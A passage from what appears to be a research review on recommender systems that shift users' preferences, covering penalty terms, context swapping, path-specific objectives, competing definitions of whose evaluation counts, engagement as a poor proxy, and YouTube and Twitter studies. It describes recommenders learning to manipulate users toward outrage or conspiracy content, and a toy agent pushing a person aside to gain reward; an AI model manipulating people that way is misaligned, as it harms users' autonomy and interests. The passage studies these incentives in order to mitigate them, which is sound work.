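A company would not want to train such a system on real people, because a half-trained recommender might do the harm that the penalty is meant to prevent. Carroll and colleagues also trained one on users simulated by their estimation network. When they tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 scored by the recommender trained directly on those users.

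### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the news app adds a term to its engagement score for how valuable each visit is according to the reader's original values. If that term has a weight of 1, showing reporting gives the higher total score over ten visits but not over longer periods.

| Visits | Reporting, weight 1 | Outrage, weight 1 | Reporting, weight 1.5 | Outrage, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
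| 10 | 120 | 115 | 150 | 135 |
| 15 | 180 | 180 | 225 | 210 |
| 20 | 240 | 245 | 300 | 285 |

Once the reader values outrage at 9, each outrage visit produces 3 points more engagement than a reporting visit but scores 2 points lower by the original values. With a penalty weight of 1, outrage therefore gains 1 point per visit, which eventually makes up for its early losses. With a weight of 1.5, the gain and the penalty cancel, so outrage never recovers the 15 points it lost at the beginning. The horizon theorem works the same way. A one-time penalty can only delay the point at which changing the user becomes worthwhile, while a large enough penalty on every step can keep it from ever becoming worthwhile.

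To choose a weight of 1.5, the designer has to know that the reader's taste for outrage will stop rising at 9. A designer who expected it to stop at 8 would calculate that a weight of 1 was enough, and the app would then switch to outrage for anyone it expected to make more than fifteen visits. The estimation network likewise underestimated how far the long-horizon recommender moved users.

### Whether a random feed is natural

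Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call penalizing unwanted preference shifts promising but criticize using a random feed to define acceptable ones. People don't develop their tastes by watching a random feed. A random feed also depends on the platform's catalog, so a platform full of outrage clips would have a baseline full of them.

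A random feed can cause the change it is supposed to help detect. Suppose the news app's random feed alternates between reporting and outrage, starting with reporting. After ten visits it has shown five outrage clips, and the reader values outrage at 9, the same as after ten outrage visits in a row. If we score each visit by the values the reader would have had at that point under this feed, ten outrage visits total 60, and so do ten reporting visits. Because the totals are equal, outrage stays 15 points ahead if this is the only baseline added to the objective, whatever weight it is given.

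The second baseline helps here. With all three terms weighted equally, reporting scores higher over ten visits, 180 to 175, but lower over twelve, 216 to 219. Carroll and colleagues defend combining the measures as a way to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value. They also present the random feed as an approximation, and a company could replace it with another baseline, such as a chronological feed. The company would still need to justify that choice, because a chronological feed favors whoever posts most often.

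### Withholding credit for the change

A penalty for change also discourages changes that have good causes. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system a reason to preserve people's preferences and giving it no reason to change them. They think the second approach is often better, because people also change their preferences after hearing good arguments or evidence.

Context swapping runs several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every step, each learner moves to the next copy. If a learner gives up reward now to make the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit. The sacrifice therefore gives the first learner no advantage when the outer loop selects the best performers. This works only if the copies don't affect one another and there are more learners than steps between selections.

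In the unit tests described earlier, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exceptions were small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, the supposedly myopic agent ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without swapping and in none with it.

Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, in the toy news recommender. When they combined it with the outer loop, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. They suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies drift apart, so a learner moved to another copy arrives among users who need different recommendations.

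Another limit is that swapping groups of readers between feeds doesn't stop a feed from changing what readers value, although it does keep the feed from getting all the benefit of that change. Suppose the news app's company tests an outrage feed against a reporting feed and swaps the two groups after every visit. Each reader gets outrage every other time, so the outrage feed scores 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. That totals 60, the same as reporting, whereas outrage led by 75 to 60 when the groups weren't swapped. But after ten visits every reader has seen five outrage clips and values outrage at 9, so the outrage feed outscores the reporting feed on every visit from then on.

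### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general method. It calls part of an environment delicate if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and acting on it deliberately could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent should respond to the delicate part but never use it as a means to an end.

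In the causal diagram described earlier, a recommendation can raise later reward by changing the user's interests, which then change the clicks. It can also raise later reward in other ways, for instance by making the user more likely to return. A path-specific objective counts the effects of a recommendation on reward except those that pass through the user's interests. To calculate it, the designer simulates the future under each possible recommendation but replaces the user's interests with the values they would have had anyway. The agent then can't raise its score by changing those interests. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to fill in the values:

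- Simulate how interests would develop under a policy the designer trusts.
- Assume a rule for how interests develop by themselves.
- Assume that interests stay as they are now.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short route. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as though the person will keep blocking the short route, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route.

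The news app would behave similarly if it assumed that interests stay as they are. At first it would plan as though outrage will always be worth 4, and it would show reporting however far ahead it planned. But if a few chance trials raised the reader's value for outrage to 7, it would plan as though outrage will always be worth 7 and switch to outrage for good, as the myopic app did. Its advantage over the myopic app is that it can still plan for other things, such as whether clickbait will drive readers away.

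Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a platform may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping also reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

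None of the methods stopped the drift. The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they add that this could fail if the content that most interests a person, given their present views, would also radicalize them.

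A path-specific objective addresses planned influence but not unplanned influence. A penalty covers both, since it doesn't depend on how the change came about, but it also counts changes that users welcome. Both approaches need a model of how preferences would have developed otherwise. Path-specific objectives need one in principle as well as in practice, because experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects that extend beyond one step. The designer has to rely on a simulation or on further causal assumptions.

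Facebook used a cruder remedy: it ranked borderline videos lower, which it could do without estimating anyone's preferences. This works only when a company already knows which items it wants people to see less often.

### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Each method depends on a choice of which version of a person should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such choices in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. Several rely on the inaction policy described earlier.

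| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It pays to turn people into versions of themselves who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Objections from earlier versions of the person count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in the starting preferences or pursue them after the person has come to hate the result |
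| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become under inaction | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only under policies that leave preferences to develop as they would under inaction | Often only inaction meets the condition |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | It can still favor clickbait, and it gives up planning |
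| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer as the correct one | Someone has to choose, and serving that version can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

Final reward favors changing the user even sooner than real-time reward does, though it seems sensible because people often understand an experience better afterwards. After three outrage clips, the news reader values outrage at 7 and would rate all three clips at 7, for a total of 21 against 18 for reporting. Real-time reward favors outrage only from the sixth visit.

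Optimizing initial reward avoids this but can keep people's preferences from changing at all. A penalty for moving away from initial preferences has the same problem, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that blindly minimizing that distance would produce a system that tries to keep preferences static. The 2024 paper describes a case in which Bob, from the earlier example, is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. The best policy by those initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he loses interest by chance, to convert him again against his current wishes. Retraining at intervals may not help, because by then he will have asked for more of the same. Platforms face a version of this problem because an earlier recommender may already have shaped an existing user's "initial" preferences.

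An objective based on a person's initial preferences can also give an AI a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it even though he is unhappy. The result is the same if the AI serves the preferences he would have developed without its influence, provided he would have kept the ambition.

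ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the acceptable policies, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would approve of, but such agreement may be rare. Suppose the news app's inaction policy is a feed with five reporting visits and five outrage visits. The original reader rejects any feed with more outrage, and the reader who has come to value outrage at 9 rejects any feed with less, so only the same mix is acceptable.

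Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, hand-built examples prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. But the researchers also assumed that the AI knows exactly how the person would judge everything in every state of mind. A real platform would also have to learn this, which makes its problem harder.

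### Asking people how they want to change

Some people want their tastes to change. Ashton and Franklin write that one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. He would benefit from a recommender that gradually taught him to enjoy mushrooms, but not from one that preserved his dislike. Recommendations could change his taste through the same causes whether or not he wanted the change, so Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. They propose learning people's meta-preferences, such as this wish to like mushrooms.

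People can also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such concerns preference-change preferences. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste for opera by taking a course but object if a platform instilled it because it found that opera fans spend more.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for permission before showing it. Film ratings similarly warn viewers about a film's content, though not about its effect on them. A recommender could also tell users what it believes they like. If it had inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, a user who disagreed could say so, and the system would treat the musicals they had watched as an anomaly.

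This kind of consent can depend on when the user is asked. The news reader might well refuse to become someone who values outrage at 9 if asked before the first outrage clip, but welcome the change after ten clips. Ashton and Franklin propose asking beforehand and hold that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could learn to change the meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with permission, though they don't know how easy that would be. Their proposal also depends on predicting how a single item will affect a single person, whereas Carroll and colleagues' method has predicted only how whole policies affect simulated users.

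Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They consider ParetoUD too conservative because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. In their framework, the AI tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, using only policies that meet several constraints. One limits the total conflict, over the whole period, among the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another limits how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back at the end. A third limits how far the AI's influence may depart from a baseline policy.

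The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward. A person who has come to love outrage will look back on ten outrage clips with satisfaction, and Bob will endorse his own conversion. The limit on influence has to rule out such cases, so we still have to decide which baseline to trust. The constraint on inner conflict may help when a person's tastes change but their values don't, since someone who enjoys outrage clips but still wants to be fair-minded would count as conflicted. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal. They haven't tested it or set the size of each limit, and they note that asking people about their preferences can change the answers.

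Users can also limit preference drift themselves, as the reactive users do in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. When everyone else accepts recommendations passively, a reactive user limits drift better by becoming less willing to click as it grows than by following a fixed rule. This doesn't require the platform to model preference change.

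## Engagement that misses what users want without changing it

A penalty for changing preferences doesn't help a user whose preferences never changed. Much of what people blame on recommenders changing their users could have a simpler cause, which is that engagement is a poor measure of what users have wanted all along. Suppose a reader of the news app always prefers reporting to outrage clips but can't resist tapping on the clips. The app learns from the taps and fills the feed with outrage. The app's log of this reader would look much like its log of someone who had acquired a taste for outrage.

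In the original example, engagement was an exact proxy for what users wanted, but here it is a poor one from the start. This is the more familiar form of Goodhart's law.

### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

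In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep going after it wants to stop.

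A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the user wants to be there and gains *v* − *W* per item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, at a cost of *W* per item. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value of a visit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as content gets harder to put down, with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 throughout.

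| *p* | Items the user wanted | Items the user didn't want | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, engagement nearly triples and the value of a visit falls by 90%. In the last row a visit would be worth −1.5, so the user quits. A company that watched only session length would see it grow steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user gets no value.

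Session length alone can't reveal the problem. The nine-item session in the table is worth 6, but a session of the same length would be worth 18 if the impulsive self had no influence and the reflective self wanted nine items.

The reflective self's preferences are the same in every row. The company in the model is trying to maximize what users get out of the service, and it goes wrong only by assuming that their behavior shows what they want.

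Content that is hard to put down may also be better. If *v* in the example rose from 3 toward 4 as *p* rose from 0 toward 1, the user would do best at a *p* of about 0.55, with a net value of 11.5. Engagement would still peak where the net value is zero. Engagement can also mislead without any temptation, when content takes longer to give people what they came for. Viewers may stay for a series of long instructional videos when they would have been happier with one short video.

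Users can try to correct the recommender by turning down tempting content. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out how much restraint this takes in a similar model. Its result implies that if tempting content keeps a user for ten items and the content they want keeps them for five, the user must turn down the tempting content more than half the time before the recommender does better by offering what they want.

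Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a judgment about people, not a result of the model. To compare what each self would get, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one recommender to predict which news article a person actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They tested both on new participants and compared the results for the 2,504 whose two recommendations differed.

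The "actual" recommendations got more clicks (52% against 40%), and people enjoyed those articles more (4.02 against 3.52 on a 7-point scale). But people who got the "ideal" recommendations felt better off after reading (3.91 against 3.20) and were slightly more inclined to use the service again. Each person received only one recommendation, in one sitting, so a gradual change in taste can't explain the difference. Some people may have described as ideal whatever they thought they ought to read. A company that followed these ideal preferences would also give up some of its users' enjoyment.

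### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for the same gap on a working platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers then collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and rated the emotions in each one, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

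The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers about the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political group | +0.24 |
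| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the ranking's choices very slightly better than the newest tweets. But on politics, it selected angrier tweets that people were less likely to want.

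The same people rated both sets in one sitting, so the gap in ratings can't come from a difference in their preferences. But the study measured their preferences only once, so if Twitter had already changed what they wanted, their answers would reflect the changed preferences. The algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

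### Ranking by what people say

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them (yes, indifferent or no), and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and it left readers happier.

The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side. People asked for less hostility toward themselves, and a platform that provided it could end up showing them more of what they already believed.

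The original feed broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke them in favor of tweets without hostility, attacks on the other side fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further toward the reader's own side. The pool was also small, with only twenty tweets, about half of them selected by engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents for users to say they wanted.

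The answers may depend on what researchers ask people to judge. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 assemble a news feed for an imagined person. The participants gave weight to diversity as well as trustworthiness, perhaps because they were thinking about a whole feed instead of one post, or because the feed was for someone else. The study was very small and excluded people whose behavior already matched what they said they wanted.

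Platforms already use some data of this kind. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items in their ranking. Few users answer such surveys, so the platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in the answers. Companies may be getting better at this. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a model trained on surveys about users' interests raised engagement, retention and satisfaction on Facebook's short-video feed.

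### Posts that conflict with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with what users value. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, who described their priorities using a standard scale of 19 values, including tradition, caring and societal security. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

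A rank correlation equals 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. People's own values had a rank correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that the ranking favored. The latter correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats.

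Epstein and colleagues think that replies may help explain this. Republicans and Democrats both tended to like and repost posts that fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats, which fits earlier research showing that people sometimes reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, if 7 of a user's 100 reactions are replies and the rest are likes, the replies account for about two thirds of the weighted total. A user who argues with posts they dislike would then get more of them, and arguing with those would bring still more, so the feed would drift even though the user's values stayed fixed.

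That account is plausible but unproven, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. The engagement data consist of 961 reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the result for replies is based on only about 65. The correlation also describes the posts people replied to and doesn't show that the replies were hostile. A person's own replies can't fully explain the ranking either, because Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all leaned toward their values, yet in the main study the ranking leaned slightly against them. Other people's reactions to a post may also affect its ranking. The posts that drew the most reactions across X fit participants' values less well than the posts participants liked or reposted.

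Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. More than 90% of the recorded reactions were likes and reposts, which tended to go to content users agreed with.

People may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares most about kindness may want to read about cruelty, or to know what political opponents are saying. Such a conflict is therefore weaker evidence that engagement mismeasures what people want than their saying they don't want to see more of the same. Milli and colleagues asked people about the tweets themselves, so the smaller effects they found are more direct evidence on this question.

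### Where temptation and habit meet

In the two-selves model, past use has no effect on how much someone will want to use an app later. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that formal models of addiction include such an effect. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) built a model with both self-control problems and the effect of past use, and ran an experiment to measure them.

Habit enters their model as a stock of past use, *s*, which each period's use, *x*, adds to:

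*s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the stock fades. A larger stock makes further use more attractive, so this part of the model describes a real change in the user. Temptation is a separate term, γ*x*ₜ. The user acts as though each minute were worth γ more than it seemed beforehand, and so uses the app more than they would have chosen in advance. If γ is above zero, usage data overstate what the user wanted even when habit plays no part.

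The 2020 experiment measured how much about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. To detect habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes below over the three weeks after that. To detect temptation, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end. Access to the limits reduced the group's use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

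Habit and self-control problems compound each other, because time spent through lack of self-control today also raises demand tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add 22 minutes of use a day when habit is ignored. When they include habit, their model's estimate rises to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The larger figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds.

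Self-control problems also affect some people much more than others. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It notes that habit alone may do no harm, since it can reflect learning or an investment that pays off later. It also notes that the experiment predates the spread of short-video feeds.

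These results are good evidence that using social media increases later use, but they don't show that recommenders cause the increase. The researchers changed how much people used the apps, not what the apps recommended. They also measured demand for the apps as a whole, so a participant could have formed a habit of opening Instagram without any change in which posts they liked. Some of the lasting reduction may even have happened because people got poorer recommendations when they returned after three weeks away.

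### Telling the two explanations apart

Cunningham and colleagues describe a long-running test in which Facebook removed several quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the rules against clickbait and pages built to show ads had the biggest effects. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The decline suggests that people were clicking on things they didn't want and gradually losing interest in the service. If low-quality posts had given most of them a lasting appetite for more, their activity should have stayed high.

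A YouTube test is harder to interpret. When the company ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded a comparison group's. Viewers may have preferred the other videos all along and gradually found that YouTube had become more worthwhile. Or YouTube may have given them a taste for tabloid videos, which they lost once it ranked those videos lower.

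The experiment proposed earlier could distinguish these possibilities if researchers also asked people to choose the next day's feed in advance, when temptation is weaker. In that experiment, randomly chosen groups get outrage or reporting for months and then choose from the same items.

| Clicks on the same items | Feed chosen a day ahead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Same in both groups, with less outrage than the clicks suggest | Engagement mismeasures preferences that haven't changed |
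| More outrage in the outrage group | Same in both groups | The feed strengthened a temptation or habit but not what people want on reflection |
| More outrage in the outrage group | More outrage in the outrage group | What people want on reflection has changed, unless they have only learned what the clips are like |

The middle row matters because neither explanation covers it alone. In that case, the recommender has changed the user in a way the user would reject, and the change makes engagement a worse measure of what the user wants.

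Asking people what they want can't replace the comparison between groups. In the original example, the reader who has come to value outrage at 9 would say so if asked, and a feed that ranked by stated preference would keep showing outrage.

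## Filter bubbles and changes in taste

The idea of the filter bubble includes the worry that a narrow feed can change what people want. The internet activist Eli Pariser popularized the term in a 2011 book of that name. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, argues that people who turn on Fox News or read *The Nation* have chosen a source and can guess how it leans. They don't choose a personalized filter in the same way, and its bias is nearly impossible to see from inside. Pariser told The Marginalian (2011) that this invisibility was one of the most pernicious things about personalized filters.

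Pariser also thought that personalization could change who people are. In a passage quoted in *Blogging in the Filter Bubble* (2020), he warned of self-fulfilling identities, in which "the Internet's distorted picture of us becomes who we ..."

His argument has three parts, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Personalization narrows what people see | Compare a personalized feed with what the same person would otherwise have seen |
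| Seeing less variety makes people consume less variety | Change the feed and record what people choose |
| Consuming less variety changes what people want | Give people different feeds for a while, then offer everyone the same items |

### Bots that stand in for users

If someone's YouTube page is full of far-right videos, either the recommender or the person's own choices could be responsible. Records of what people watched usually don't include what else YouTube offered them. Researchers can have bots click on recommendations and note where they lead, but that doesn't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

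Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They started with the viewing histories of 125 real Americans, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right video and 32 of whom watched almost only centrist channels. For each person, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others stopped imitating the person and followed simple rules:

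- Always play the top video in the sidebar.
- Play a random video from the sidebar.
- Play a random video from the homepage.

The difference between the bot that imitates a person and a bot that follows a rule is an estimate of how much the person's own choices added to or subtracted from what the recommender would have served without them.

For centrist viewers, the four bots ended up watching similar material. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right video in the person's history. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' statistical model, each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.003 for the bot that played the top sidebar video, so 40 more would widen it by 0.12, or 1.5 standard deviations of the partisanship score. A separate experiment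 with far-left viewers gave similar results.

They also treat the model's positive intercept as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch. This is weaker evidence, because the intercept is the predicted gap for someone whose first 60 videos included nothing centrist, right-wing or far-right, and the experiment was mostly about people who watched many videos of each kind.

The study also used the bots to test how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. After 30 far-right videos, a bot switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from its sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still appearing on its homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar. So YouTube's recommendations adjust fairly quickly when someone changes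 what they watch, though a person, unlike a bot, has to want to make that change.

These results depend on comparing recommendations with the person's own choices. Suppose an unpersonalized version of the news app would show a reader 50% outrage clips, the personalized version shows 70%, and the reader picks outrage 90% of the time. A bot that follows the personalized feed is shown less outrage than the reader chooses, so by this method the app has a moderating effect. But the personalized version also shows the reader 20 percentage points more outrage than the unpersonalized version would. Both statements are correct, and Pariser's claim is about the second comparison.

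The experiment also covers only desktop viewing, and only after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less "borderline" content. Nobody outside the company can rerun the earlier version. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Who reaches extremist channels

Real people choose among recommendations, so it also matters which ones they follow. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020. It recorded the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended.

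Only 6.1% of participants watched a video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category that includes "anti-woke" commentators. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views of these channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one of them, and about half came through links from outside YouTube.

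Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
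| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row gives the figure most favorable to YouTube. It excludes people who found such channels through a recommendation before the study and then subscribed, although Pariser's argument is partly about them. Chen and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound, make no causal claims and note that YouTube's earlier recommender may already have reached the people most open to this material.

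The researchers also had 2018 survey answers for many participants. Those who had scored highest for hostile sexism spent far more time watching alternative channels two years later. The model predicts 0.4 minutes a week at the lowest score and 383 at the highest, although the higher figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 1,933. The attitude came before the recorded viewing, but it may not have come before all such viewing, since YouTube had been recommending videos for years by 2018.

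When someone was watching an alternative channel, 47.9% of the recommended videos also came from alternative channels. Such recommendations were very rare on mainstream news videos.

### Putting news into the feed

Unlike the two studies above, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, changed what real people saw, and did so without the company's help. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analyzed the 1,188 who stayed active. For two weeks, an extension in one group's browsers played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube's recommender would register an interest in news. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a third was a control.

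The banners had no detectable effect. The background videos did:

| Group with background news videos | Week 1 (before) | Weeks 2–3 (during) | Week 4 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.90% | 16.42% | 19.02% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.50% | 18.67% | 8.71% |
| Share watched ÷ share recommended | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.46 |

This is good evidence that exposure affects consumption. Yu and colleagues also estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in news recommendations on one day raised news viewing the next day by 0.16 points, while the effect of viewing on later recommendations was only 0.02 points.

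It is much weaker evidence of a change in taste. In week 4 people still watched about twice as much news as they had at the start, but YouTube was also still recommending more than twice as much, which could explain the extra viewing. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, divides one share by the other. If two weeks of news had given people a taste for it, we would expect them to watch more news for a given amount of recommendation than they had in week 1, but they watched slightly less. However, week 4 fell over Christmas or New Year for most participants, which could have hidden a small gain in interest.

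The participants also chose a narrower range of videos than their feeds offered. Before the experiment, conservatives' recommendations had an average political slant of 0.25, on a scale where positive numbers lean right, but the videos they watched averaged 0.56. The background videos, which came from across the political spectrum, moved both figures toward the center. A survey after the two weeks found no effect of the extra news on political attitudes.

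### Rankers built on language models

Findings about YouTube's present recommender may not apply to its successors. Companies can now give a language model a summary of what a user has watched and ask it to rank candidate videos. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, 2026) tried this with three models, using 9,848 short stretches of real viewing histories and the 30 sidebar videos that YouTube had recommended after each. YouTube and the models ranked the same 30 videos, so any difference comes from the ordering.

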